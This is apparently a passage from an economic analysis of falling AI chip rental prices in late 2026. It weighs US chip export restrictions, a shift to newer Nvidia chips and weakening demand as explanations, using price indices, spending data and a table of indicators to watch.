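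Southeast Asia's data centres depended heavily on these customers. Garcia Herrero (2026) wrote in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominated the region's market for rented computing power. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) put the share of the region's data-centre capacity linked to China at 32% to 63%. Even 32% would be a lot of capacity to fill with other customers.

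There is direct evidence that the rule released some chips. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after 19 November, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres were also looking for American customers, and the article quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute as saying they were "trying to broker it into the US".

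We can only guess how much this lowered rents. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, according to a passage from The Information that Parekh quoted. That is about 45,000 a day, so even 10,000 surplus B300s would add very little to the supply. SemiAnalysis forecast that more chips would be redirected from Asia to the United States, which could have a larger effect. The reports don't cover what happened to the 100,000 chips in Oracle's cancelled lease.

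The timing of the restrictions fits some chips' price declines better than others. The B300's price on Ornn's index peaked in mid-October, about a month before the rule and more than two weeks before the FT reported Nvidia's cap. The restrictions can't have started that decline unless sellers saw them coming. The B200's price peaked on 8 November and the H200's on 11 November, when Nvidia's cap was already public.

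Prices inside China are the best evidence that policy mattered. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by 9 November. If customers everywhere had lost interest in Nvidia's chips, that price should have fallen. A barrier between the two markets would explain why prices rose in China while rents fell abroad. However, Downing's figure predates the rule and most of the price cuts, so a December price would be more useful.

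### What the indices showed

Rents were well below their autumn peaks by 23 November, but in the week to 28 November they rose for three of the four main chips. The table combines Ornn's figures with those in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Ornn, 23 November | Change from autumn peak | EconoTimes, 28 November | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
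| B300 | $10.87 | −24% | $10.85 | −5.7% |
| B200 | $9.07 | −8.8% | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| H200 | $6.53 | −16% | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| H100 | not given | not given | $2.95 | +2.1% |

EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its figures. They are close to Ornn's and far above Silicon Data's, which listed the B200 at $6.94 on 21 November. If they come from Ornn, the B200's price regained about half of its November loss in five days.

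That recovery may not have lasted. In early December, the highest of the four B200 readings compared earlier was $8.92. If Ornn's index was one of the four, its B200 price had fallen below even its 23 November level. We can't tell whether the recovery lasted from the series in which B200 rents rose 28% between May and November, because it has only two monthly readings, neither with an exact date, according to EconoTimes.

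An index can stay high while sellers cut their asking prices, for several reasons:

- The cut may start from an unusually high price. SpaceX's old rate of about $15 was far above Ornn's price for either Blackwell chip. Its new rate of $10 to $12 was close to the market, so there was no reason for the index to fall.
- An index of completed rentals leaves out chips that nobody rents. If a neocloud offers 100 B200s at $9.00 and finds customers for 60, the index records 60 rentals at $9.00. It falls only when the neocloud accepts less for the other 40.
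- Spot indices don't cover multi-year contracts, where The Information reported the largest cuts.

A multi-year contract price can fall sharply while spot rents stay the same. Suppose a B200 costs $9.00 an hour both on the spot market and on a three-year contract. The contract price then drops 35% to $5.85, but the rent for the first year stays at $9.00. For the three years to average $5.85, the second and third years have to average about $4.28, 52% less than before. With SemiAnalysis' smaller drop of 10%, the later years would still be 15% cheaper.

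Customers and sellers seem to have expected much lower rents in 2028 and 2029. A brief surplus caused by policy should instead reduce current rents the most and barely affect rents in those later years.

### Passing surplus, newer chips or weaker demand?

Policy explains why the B300s meant for Chinese customers were unsold, and it fits the high prices inside China. It doesn't explain why B300 rental prices began falling in October or why prices for long contracts fell so much.

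Newer chips explain the long contracts better. JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to grow 43% in 2027, to 23.3 million. A customer that signed a three-year lease on Blackwells in November would still be paying for them long after Rubin chips became widely available, so it would have reason to insist on a lower rent.

In the last week of November, the H200's rent rose 14.7%, while the B300, the newest of the four chips in the table, was the only one whose rent fell. Customers therefore weren't simply moving from Hopper to Blackwell, since that should have lowered the H200's rent and kept the B300's steady. EconoTimes offers one possible explanation, that traders may have expected the supply of B300s to improve.

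Some evidence also suggests that demand was weakening in general. Brokers said that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the extra ones, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Companies that had hoarded servers would do the same once they stopped fearing they would run out, so this doesn't necessarily mean people were using AI less.

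Growth in business spending on AI had also slowed. Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, tracks what tens of thousands of American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These businesses' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said usage was no longer growing fast enough to make up for falling token prices.

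Glyman's claim goes slightly further than Ramp's figures support, because total spending still rose, so usage must have grown a little faster than prices fell. The number of chips needed depends on usage rather than spending, and usage in the week to 15 November was 27% higher than a month earlier. Ramp's data doesn't cover consumers or foreign companies, but it is the most direct evidence on demand from those weeks, and it doesn't suggest a slump.

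Dell raised its full-year earnings forecast by 16%, and its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expected demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. Dell sells AI servers, so its forecast is weaker evidence than Ramp's data. SemiAnalysis didn't think the market had peaked either. It assumed a GB300 would rent for about $12 an hour, which would still make new Blackwell projects very profitable, since an owner paying 10% for financing breaks even at about $3.22 an hour.

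Large price drops had also reversed before. In May, the H200's rental price on Ornn's index fell about 40% in three weeks, from $7 to about $4, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*, which attributed the drop to the arrival of Blackwell. By 11 November the H200 was renting for about $7.80. The $7 price in May was probably a brief spike, since the H200 was at about $3.15 on the same index in late April. An index that moves this much can fall 16% in two weeks without a lasting change in the market.

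General weakening is the least likely of the three explanations on this evidence, and the other two probably both contributed. Prices and usage in early 2027 should help to separate them:

| What to watch | Surplus caused by policy | Shift to newer chips | General weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents outside China | Recover once other customers take the released chips | Fall for Hopper and Blackwell but hold up for Rubin | Fall for every generation |
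| Black-market prices in China | Stay high | Fall for older chips only | Fall for every generation |
| Token use | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Slows sharply or falls |
| Anthropic's computing costs | Keep rising | Keep rising, with more spent on newer chips | Level off or fall |
| SpaceX's 50,000 H200s | Find a tenant at $5 or more | Find a tenant only below $5 | Stay empty even at a much lower rent |
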